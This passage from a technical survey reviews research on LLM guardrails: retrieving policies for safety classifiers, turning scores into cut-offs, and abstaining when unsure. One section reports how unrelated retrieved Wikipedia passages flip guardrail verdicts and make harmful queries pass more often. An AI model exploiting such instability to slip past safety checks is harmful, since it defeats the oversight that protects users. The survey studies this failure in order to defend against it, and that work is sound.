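A model needs the text of any rule it couldn't have inferred. *LPG* (2026) tested this on two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B and on DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply written policies. Without the policies, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. F1, which had ranged from 27% to 57%, fell below 6% because the models labeled almost everything safe. As with the factual benchmarks, part of the drop is due to the task itself, since the labels depend on the policies.

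In a second test, the researchers removed only the rule that each unsafe text had broken, so the correct verdict became "safe". The version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering changed its verdict in 82% of cases, while DynaGuard did so in only 36%. DynaGuard may therefore have relied on a general idea of harm from its training, which would be a problem for a shop with different rules. Safety training also hurt performance on Bluesky. Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.24 on random posts when given Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44.

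Giving a model one rule at a time can help. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of written policies, the guardrail gpt-oss-safeguard-120B scored 23.6% when it applied a whole policy and 52.4% when it judged each rule separately. Large general models gained less. This supports using retrieval with smaller guardrails, but the test supplied the relevant text, and a real search can select the wrong rule.

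Similarity search does not reliably find the rule that applies. The sentence about the damaged cord could break a rule that reads "do not contradict the manufacturer's instructions", even though the two share no important words. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested this on 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had reported as biased, with the neutrality policy divided into 119 rules. A model rewrote each sentence using the rules it received. It fixed about 61% of the violations when the best similarity search chose the rules, and 68% when they were chosen for their usefulness in the task. Retrieving more rules by similarity did not consistently improve the results. The study measured how well models correct violations, so the effect on detecting them could differ.

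*PolicyGuard* (2026) found a similar advantage when a language model, instead of an embedding search, selected the relevant paragraphs of five confidentiality agreements. But neither method did much better than giving the judge the whole agreement, so an operator with a short policy may not need a search.

### With and without retrieved policy

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few comparisons on model responses, the test material closest to drafts. CourtGuard retrieves three passages from safety policies. One copy of a language model then argues that the response is unsafe, another defends it, and each replies once. A judge rates the breach of policy and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe.

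This table gives the average accuracy on three sets of responses, 960 in all, calculated from the paper's results.

| Retrieved text | GPT-oss-20B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Passages from one policy | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Passages from two policies | 87.2% | 86.9% |

The judge was already right more than 80% of the time without a policy, which fits the idea that models need less help with widely recognised harms. By comparison, judges in Kumar and colleagues' factual tests had close to chance accuracy without the source.

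The gain from two policies doesn't clearly show that retrieval helps. When Suleymanov and colleagues removed the policies, they also removed the rating for policy breaches, which changed how the judge scored responses. A simpler judge with no policy and no debate, also based on Llama 3 70B, matched CourtGuard's average accuracy of 86% across all eight of the paper's tests.

CourtGuard's clearer advantage is that an operator can replace its policies. It judged 90 of 100 Wikipedia edits correctly when the safety policies were replaced with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. GPT-oss-20B without CourtGuard got 86 right, and a version of that model trained to follow written policies also got 90.

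In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail to choose which policies to apply when it checks the actions of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The guardrail reads a record of what the agent did and short descriptions of the available policies, requests the full text of up to five, and then gives a verdict. Its average F1 over six benchmarks was 88.2%, compared with 85.8% for a version trained without policy selection. Much of that gain came from a benchmark with only unsafe examples, where false alarms can't lower the score. Without that benchmark, the gain is 1.6 points.

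The guardrail picked the right policy 99.4% of the time when it had 10 to choose from and 97.1% of the time when it had 50. Yet F1 rose from 86.1% to 87.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the other policies provided useful context.

### Rules from past mistakes

An operator can also write new rules from the mistakes that users report, but one mistaken complaint could then become a rule that affects thousands of drafts. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) argue in *LiSA* that careless retrieval is riskier in a guardrail than in most systems that learn from experience, because one wrongly retrieved rule can leak private data or block legitimate work.

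LiSA turns reported mistakes into general rules and counts how often each rule later proves right ($s$) or wrong ($c$). It treats the rule's unknown accuracy as following a Beta distribution and takes a cautious estimate from the low end:

$$\text{confidence}=Q_\delta\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)\big),$$

where $Q_\delta$ is the value that the accuracy has only a probability $\delta$ of falling below. With $\delta=0.1$, a rule that has been right once and never wrong gets a confidence of $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$. A rule that has been right 20 times gets $0.1^{1/21}\approx0.90$. Both have a perfect record, but only the second would pass a cut-off of 0.8.

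The guardrail retrieves rules by similarity and discards general rules whose confidence is too low. Where similar cases have had different verdicts, it also retrieves narrower rules, along with their counts. If no rules remain, the original guardrail decides alone. LiSA did better than the original guardrail in simulated use on three datasets about privacy and harmful agent behaviour, and it still worked well when 20% of the reports were wrong.

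### Rules that depend on facts

A guardrail can't apply some safety rules without checking facts. To enforce a rule against sending asylum seekers to unsafe or nonexistent services, for example, it has to find out whether the organisation named in the draft exists. Mozilla.ai built a guardrail that can search the web for this purpose. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports a test in which 35 conference participants compared judges with and without such tools on the same responses.

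The judges with and without tools gave the same verdict 90% of the time. The report gives no correct labels, so this agreement rate can't show whether search made the verdicts more accurate. The rate also depends on the judge model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, but GPT-5 Nano averaged only 0.2, so its two versions were usually almost the same. In one case, search exposed a factual error that the judge without tools had missed, and the verdict changed from a pass to borderline.

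### Harmless text that changes verdicts

All these systems retrieve text chosen to help with the safety decision. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a guardrail receives text that should not affect its decision. This can easily happen in a RAG system if the guardrail reads the retrieved passages along with the user's question.

The researchers tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and used BM25 to find five Wikipedia passages for each. As input guardrails, the models judged each query with and without its passages. As output guardrails, they judged 54,179 responses from eight language models. Only the query shown with each response changed between the two conditions.

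The measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the passages change the verdict:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{cases where the verdict with passages differs from the verdict without}}{\text{all cases}}$$

It doesn't require correct labels, so it is cheap to compute, but it counts corrections and new mistakes alike.

Input verdicts flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from about 3% to 24% depending on the guardrail. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. Every query was harmful, so changes from unsafe to safe were errors, and these made up 72% of changes on average. The share of harmful queries the guardrails missed rose by about 7 percentage points.

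Output verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases, with a range of 5% to 15%. The responses did not come with correct labels, so the researchers labelled 150 of the flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail. Of these, 64% went from correct to incorrect. The share was 80% for Llama Guard 4 but 33% for Llama Guard 3, so most of Llama Guard 3's sampled flips were corrections.

Some verdicts might have flipped even without the passages, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same input, as the judge used by Pavlíček et al. did. She et al. set their models to minimise randomness but don't report how often a repeated check gave a different verdict. If a guardrail is usually right, random changes would also mostly turn correct verdicts into wrong ones.

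Their results for harmless queries suggest that the effect on input guardrails isn't just noise. On 1,569 safe queries that sound dangerous, about 14% of input verdicts flipped, and only 33% of those flips were for the worse. The passages made the guardrails more likely to judge queries safe, so they raised fewer false alarms on safe queries but missed some harmful ones. The researchers suggest that guardrails associate encyclopedic text with safe content. Output guardrails showed no clear tendency in either direction. In a hand-labelled sample of 200 flips, 50 of them from safe queries, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe.

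A single passage caused most of the instability. For GPT-oss-20B as an output guardrail, the flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other models changed less. Adding passages could still increase the share of flips that were for the worse. For Llama Guard 4 as an input guardrail, that share rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

The retrieved passages' relevance had a modest effect. Replacing them with random passages reduced the output flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five guardrails. Results were mixed for input guardrails, and Llama Guard 4 became less stable with random passages. Replacing BM25 with an embedding search generally reduced flips but didn't eliminate them.

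Some of the passages may have been harmful. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), whose method She and colleagues followed, found that 5.3% of its retrieved documents contained unsafe answers to the harmful questions. Even so, harmful passages wouldn't justify the output flips, because the guardrail was supposed to judge only the response, which hadn't changed.

### Two weak remedies

She and colleagues first gave GPT-oss-120B more computation for reasoning. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 points for inputs and 1.5 points for outputs. They tried the same with GPT-oss-20B, but it used up its token limit before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

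They also rewrote the guardrails' prompts to include an instruction to ignore retrieved passages. This reduced the flip rate for all five output guardrails and three of the five input guardrails. However, for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse. It is more reliable to send the guardrail only the user's question and the draft, without the passages.

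### Why retrieval can both help and harm

These findings are compatible because the retrieved texts have different roles. Class-RAG's labelled cases and CourtGuard's policy passages show the guardrail what counts as safe or unsafe. A Wikipedia article on explosives covers the same subject as a request for bomb-making instructions, but it has no guidance on whether an assistant should answer. Irrelevant documents also reduced recall somewhat in Kumar and colleagues' factual checks.

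Retrieving rules or cases doesn't always help, though. Class-RAG did worse with poorly matched examples than with none, and retrieving similar posts led the Bluesky models to flag harmless ones. Both searches found the closest cases available, but those cases didn't reliably indicate the right verdict.

Training and the way retrieved text is presented may also explain part of the difference. Class-RAG's classifier was trained to use retrieved examples, which were clearly marked in its prompt. The guardrails tested by She and colleagues received passages inside the user's message and had no special training for them. Testing the same guardrail on the same drafts with a relevant rule, an irrelevant rule and an encyclopedia article would separate these explanations, but none of these studies does so.

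Withholding all retrieved text would be a mistake for the kettle draft, because a general guardrail might not flag "safe to use" without the safety sheet. The shop could run two checks. A general safety guardrail would receive only the customer's question and the draft, while a separate judge would also receive the safety sheet and the shop's rule on damaged appliances. To test whether the returns policy or other background text affects either check, the shop can run a few hundred old drafts with and without that text and count how many verdicts change. Staff would then need to read only those drafts.

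## Turning a score into a decision

A check that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. In Sinha's test on HaluEval, GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the wrong answers and flagged 7% of the correct ones. Suppose a judge with those rates checks 1,000 of the shop's drafts, 50 of which contain an error. It catches about 34 of the 50 ($0.67\times50=33.5$) and flags about 67 of the other 950 ($0.07\times950=66.5$). Only about a third of those 100 flags are right. If half the drafts had contained an error, about 91% of the flags would have been right.

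Published precision figures often come from tests with a much higher share of errors than a shop would see. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the manual for a guardrail that checks text against the operator's own documents, gives a precision of 0.789 at a recall of 0.95. Half of the 300 test statements were wrong, so these figures imply a false positive rate of about 25%. If 5% of a shop's drafts contained an error, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.16.

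### Setting the cut-off from costs

The right cut-off depends on how much a missed error costs compared with a false alarm. Suppose the shop tries two cut-offs on its 1,000 drafts, where a higher score means an error is more likely. A false alarm costs $1 in staff time.

| | Errors missed | Good drafts flagged | Total cost if a missed error costs $10 | Total cost if a missed error costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
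| Higher cut-off | 16 | 67 | $227 | $387 |
| Lower cut-off | 5 | 240 | $290 | $340 |

The lower cut-off catches 11 more errors but flags 173 more good drafts, so it is better only if a missed error is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

There is a simple formula when the score is the actual probability $p$ that the draft contains an error. If a missed error costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, passing the draft has an expected cost of $pM$ and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. The guardrail should therefore flag the draft when

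$$p>\frac{F}{M+F}.$$

With $M=\$20$ and $F=\$1$, the cut-off is $1/21$, or about 5%. But a judge's score of 0.05 rarely means that 5% of drafts with that score contain an error, so most operators have to compare cut-offs on labelled drafts, as in the table.

Different errors can also need different cut-offs. A wrong promise about postage costs the shop a few dollars, but the advice about the damaged cord could injure somebody, so the shop should accept many more false alarms about safety. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* makes a similar point about financial applications, which may need a high threshold even though that blocks more responses.

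In AWS's product, the score measures how well the source supports the draft, so a higher threshold blocks more. OpenAI's score measures confidence that the text contains an error, so a higher threshold flags less. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7 and moving towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors or towards 0.8–0.9 to avoid borderline flags. If an operator switches between the two products, the same threshold will have a different meaning.

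### When to reset it

A cut-off can become wrong even if the guardrail hasn't changed. If the shop improves its assistant so that only 10 drafts in 1,000 contain an error, the lower cut-off will catch about two more errors than the higher one and flag about 180 more good drafts. The lower cut-off would then be justified only if a missed error cost more than 80 times as much as a false alarm.

A new model can also change the scores. AWS offers two versions of its grounding check and warns that they can score the same response differently, so operators should retest their thresholds before switching.

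To reset the cut-off, the shop needs recent drafts that staff have labelled, including some that the guardrail passed. If staff read only the flagged drafts, they can measure precision but not how many errors the guardrail missed.

### Searching only when the judge is unsure

A guardrail with a single cut-off must decide every case, but the judge described in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) can leave some to a person. It first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and decides again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. The same researchers' earlier system, SAGE, ran a search for every answer it judged.

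They measure uncertainty from the probability $p$ that the judge assigns to the verdict "true":

$$U=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The uncertainty is 0 when the judge assigns a probability of 1 to either verdict and about 0.69 when it assigns both verdicts equal probability. A probability of 0.99 gives an uncertainty of 0.056, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.673.

If $v_1$ and $U_1$ are the verdict and uncertainty without search, and $v_2$ and $U_2$ are those with search, the rule is

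$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}v_1 & \text{if } U_1\le t_1\\ v_2 & \text{if } U_1>t_1 \text{ and } U_2\le t_2\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $t_1=0.1$, the judge would decide the first of those two cases from memory, but would search before deciding the second. The system uses the original question as the search query and gives the judge the titles and short extracts of the top three results.

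### The error bound

The operator chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the share of accepted verdicts that may be wrong. To find thresholds that meet it, Badshah and colleagues run the judge on cases with known answers, both with and without search. For each pair of thresholds, they count the verdicts the rule would accept, $m$, and how many of those are wrong, $w$. The observed error rate $w/m$ could be low by luck, so they calculate an upper bound on the true rate:

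$$R_{\text{upper}}=\text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\;w+1,\;m-w)$$

A draw from a Beta distribution with these two parameters falls below the BetaInv value with probability $1-\delta$. For any one pair of thresholds, the true error rate exceeds the bound with probability at most $\delta$, which the researchers set to 5%. They then choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound at or below $\alpha$.

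Suppose a pair accepts 100 verdicts and 13 are wrong. If the true error rate were 20%, the chance of 13 or fewer errors would be only 4.7%. The bound is therefore just under 20%, and the pair meets a limit of 20%. With 14 errors, the chance would be 8%, the bound would rise to about 21%, and the pair would fail. More labelled cases narrow the gap between the observed error rate and the bound, so a pair that accepts 1,000 verdicts could have up to 178 wrong and still pass.

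Meeting a strict limit requires a long run of correct verdicts. For a 5% limit, a pair must accept at least 59 verdicts with no errors, because $0.95^{59}$ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05.

### How many cases the judge could decide

Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of four general-knowledge datasets. Two models answered them, and four small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters judged the answers. In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers set the thresholds on half the cases and tested them on the other half. This table shows the share of cases decided when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers.

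| | Without search, 20% limit | With search, 20% limit | With search, 10% limit | With search, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 63% | 12% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 4% | 0% |

The rise from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks because a 20% limit is loose. With search, this judge was wrong about 21% of the time on NQ-Open, so it could meet the limit by discarding a few doubtful verdicts. On TriviaQA and PopQA, it met the limit without abstaining.

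At a 5% limit, no judge decided more than 1% of cases on NQ-Open or 2% on HotpotQA, because the judges' uncertainty scores didn't identify enough highly reliable verdicts. Training a small addition to the judge to predict the judge's mistakes helped in some cases. At the same limit, it raised the share of cases decided on PopQA from 0% to 71% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 12% to 0%. The method needs access to the judge's internals, which commercial services usually don't provide.

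The judges also decided fewer cases when a stronger model wrote the answers. For Llama 3.1 70B's answers to NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B decided 47% of cases at the 20% limit. Retrieving nine pages instead of three didn't help. The share of cases decided for Llama's answers barely changed on three datasets and fell from 48% to 36% on PopQA.

### How much of the gain came from evidence

The judge received a different prompt after the search, and that prompt alone could have changed its verdicts or confidence. Badshah and colleagues tested this by running the second prompt with no search results in it. On HotpotQA, the share decided at a 20% limit was 5% with the first prompt alone, 57% with the empty second prompt and 74% with real evidence. About three quarters of the gain appeared without any evidence. The researchers nevertheless state that the versions without retrieval reached at most 7%, which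 is the figure for asking the judge to review its own verdict. They didn't report the empty-prompt test for NQ-Open, so we don't know how much of the gain there came from search.

Search raised the judge's uncertainty in 14% of cases on PopQA, 20% on TriviaQA, 28% on NQ-Open and 29% on HotpotQA. This often happened when the extracts were only partly relevant or the sources disagreed. A rise in uncertainty can be useful, because the judge should abstain when conflicting pages increase its uncertainty.

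A judge that is confident and wrong is a more serious problem, because it never searches. One judge accepted Steve Carell as the voice of a surfing character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called this "a well-documented fact". It corrected itself when given search results that named Johnny Depp. In live use, it would get those results only if its probabilities showed doubt despite its confident wording.

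### Limits of the guarantee

The bound holds for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but Badshah and colleagues search for the best pair among as many as a million. Some pairs will do well on the labelled cases by luck, and the search is more likely to pick those. To allow for this, the researchers also tried dividing $\delta$ by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, $\delta$ falls from 0.05 to 0.00000005, and the smallest error-free group that can meet a 20% limit grows from 14 verdicts to 76.

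This correction reduced the share decided from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. It is too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, so a valid guarantee probably allows a share between the corrected and uncorrected figures. Without the correction, the average error rate in the tests stayed below the limit, typically around 18% for a limit of 20%, but the rate for a particular pair of thresholds could still exceed it. An operator can avoid the problem by choosing the pair on one set of labelled drafts and calculating the bound for that pair on another.

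The guarantee also depends on the web staying similar. To test this, the researchers repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later and kept the old thresholds. The overlap between the old and new sets of pages averaged 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, where 1 means identical. Error rates stayed below the limit, and on HotpotQA the share decided at a 20% limit fell only from 74% to 72%. But the questions, answers and judge were the same, and a change to any of them requires new thresholds.

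The results also depend on how answers are labeled. A small language model labeled answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. When the researchers required an exact match instead, the share that Qwen3-14B decided at a 15% limit on NQ-Open fell from 56% to 0%.

For a guardrail, the main weakness is that the limit covers both missed errors and false alarms. If 5% of the shop's drafts contain an error, a judge that passes every draft is wrong on only 5% of them, so it meets a 20% limit without catching any errors. The shop would need a separate limit on missed errors, which conformal calibration can provide.

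### What to do with a flagged draft

Blocking is the simplest action and the safest when any error could do harm, but the user gets a standard message instead of an answer. It works only if the guardrail holds the response back until the check is finished. AWS warns that its relevance check may mark a response as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it if the application shows text as the model writes it.

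Blocking whole drafts is wasteful when the guardrail flags many individual claims. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (Bokkasam and Pankaj D, 2026) describes a system for banks and insurers that compares each claim with the retrieved passages. It flagged 12–15% of the claims written by an 8-billion-parameter model. The system can remove a flagged claim without telling the reader, mark it "not verified", or send it to a person instead of blocking the whole draft.

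The kettle reply would still be usable without the promise about postage, but removing the 60-day claim would leave the customer without a deadline. If the guardrail wrongly removed an exception, the remaining text could become false. A warning keeps the claim but leaves the reader to work out whether it is true. That may suit an employee who can check the policy, but a customer who reads "safe to use with a damaged cord (not verified)" might still plug the kettle in.

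Rewriting can correct a claim if the source contains the right answer. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the manual for another commercial check, describes a correction feature that is still in preview. In one example, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the draft gives 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the feature changes the draft to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This drops the date, so a customer who asks a year later may get an outdated rate with no warning. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* notes that the feature brings the text closer to the documents but doesn't guarantee that the result is accurate.

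Tests of rewriting have had mixed results. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, feedback from a judge without the source did more harm than good, and even feedback from a judge that had the source didn't always help. After a rewrite, the guardrail should therefore check the whole draft again, including the parts it had already approved. If the draft fails the second check, the guardrail should block it or send it to a person rather than keep rewriting.

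Human review takes the most staff time per draft. If a staff member needs two minutes for each one, the 100 flags in the earlier example take 3 hours and 20 minutes, two thirds of it spent on drafts with nothing wrong. Abstentions can add much more work. A judge that decided only 2% of cases, as Qwen3-8B did on NQ-Open at a 10% limit, would leave 980 of 1,000 drafts to staff, or almost 33 hours of work. Badshah and colleagues' tests didn't include human reviewers, so the real time per case could be quite different. Flags add less work where a clinician already edits each draft before sending it, as in Stanford's clinics.

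The shop can combine these actions. For the kettle reply, the guardrail could correct the return period using the policy, remove the promise about postage and send the advice about the cord to a person.

### Three commercial services

Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell or publish checks of this kind. The table summarises their documentation.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
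| Reference text | The application supplies it | The application supplies it | The guardrail searches a document store |
| Result | Scores for grounding and relevance | Grounded or ungrounded | Flag and confidence score |
| Threshold | 0 to 0.99 for each score | None described | 0 to 1 |
| Median delay | Not given | Not given | 7 seconds with the default model |
| Accuracy | Not given | Not given | AUROC of 0.876 with the default model |

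Amazon's check accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 of the user's question and 5,000 of the response. It combines all the sources before comparing them with the response. The original version, now called Classic, is so strict that reasonable inferences and conversational phrases lower the grounding score, so a friendly opening to the kettle reply could lower its score.

In October 2026, AWS added a Standard tier that accepts reasoning and conversation and scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends it when the strict check blocks too many valid responses, and advises operators to introduce it first where mistakes matter least. The Standard tier supports more languages than Classic, which handles only English, French and Spanish, but its grounding checks are available in only 11 AWS regions. It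 may also process requests in a different region from the one that received them, which could be a problem for organisations that restrict where their data may go.

Classic remains the default tier. If an operator updates a guardrail that uses Standard and omits the tier setting, the guardrail reverts to Classic, and the operator's thresholds may no longer suit it.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that runs individual safeguards and returns numerical scores. The application then decides whether to block, pass, retry or log.

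Microsoft's check has a fast mode that gives only a verdict and a slower one that explains which parts of the text are ungrounded and why. Operators specify whether the text is medical or general, and whether it is a summary or an answer to a question. The check officially supports only English. As Microsoft described the process in 2024, it detects ungrounded segments, explains them and then rewrites them, with the last two steps optional.

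OpenAI's guardrail does its own search, so it can find documents that the assistant never read. But if the judge returns a malformed answer, the guardrail flags no error, reports a confidence of 0, and adds a message about the failure. An application that reads only the flag will pass the draft unchecked. For high-risk text, the operator should treat that message as a reason to retry or block.

OpenAI tested the guardrail on statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, using 15 of their financial filings as the reference text. GPT-5-mini had the highest AUROC, at 0.934, while the larger GPT-5 scored 0.854. These models are now several generations old, so the results mainly show how the guardrail behaves under different conditions.

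The guardrail's performance can change with the size of the document store. As the store grew from 1 to 105 megabytes, the default model's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.802, the largest drop among the four models, yet the manual describes this model as the most stable. The manual also states that GPT-5 gets much worse with larger stores, although GPT-5 had its best AUROC, 0.866, with the largest store. An operator who adds documents should retest the guardrail instead of relying on the manual's summary.

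An outside comparison suggests that such checks can do poorly on specialised text. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested seven tools on 483 answers to health professionals' questions about medicines. Amazon's check classified 62.3% of the answers correctly, even though the testers had chosen its threshold on the same data. Passing every answer would have scored about 55%. Microsoft's check had an F1 of only 22–24% for locating the incorrect passages, and the testers had to leave out 39% of the answers because their sources exceeded its 55,000-character limit.

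Blue Guardrails built this benchmark and sells a competing product that scored 94.4% on it, so that result needs independent confirmation. The comparison also predates Amazon's Standard tier, and the Classic check's strict rules may have contributed to its low score.

### Delay and cost

OpenAI's default model took a median of 7 seconds per check, but one check in 20 took more than 43 seconds. GPT-5 took a median of 34 seconds, and one check in 20 took almost nine minutes or longer. Bokkasam and Pankaj D aim to deliver an entire answer in under two seconds. A customer service chat therefore needs a time limit for the check and a rule for what to do when time runs out, whereas an email reply can usually wait.

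Turning off the judge's written explanations reduced OpenAI's median delay by 40% on average without making detection worse. The shop could leave them off during the first check and request an explanation only for drafts that go to staff. Searching only when the judge is unsure also saves time, but how much varies by model and dataset. At a 20% error limit on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B decided 45% of cases without a search, while Qwen3-4B decided only 9%. On NQ-Open and HotpotQA, all the judges relied mostly on search.

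Staff time spent reviewing flagged drafts can cost more than the automated checks. At the prices in Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, checking 1,000 drafts with ten claims each would cost $0.50 with the decision model Jev and $89 with GPT-6 Astra. Reviewing 100 flagged drafts at two minutes each would cost $100 if staff cost $30 an hour. A more expensive model can therefore save money overall if it raises fewer false alarms, although GPT-6 Astra raised more than Jev.
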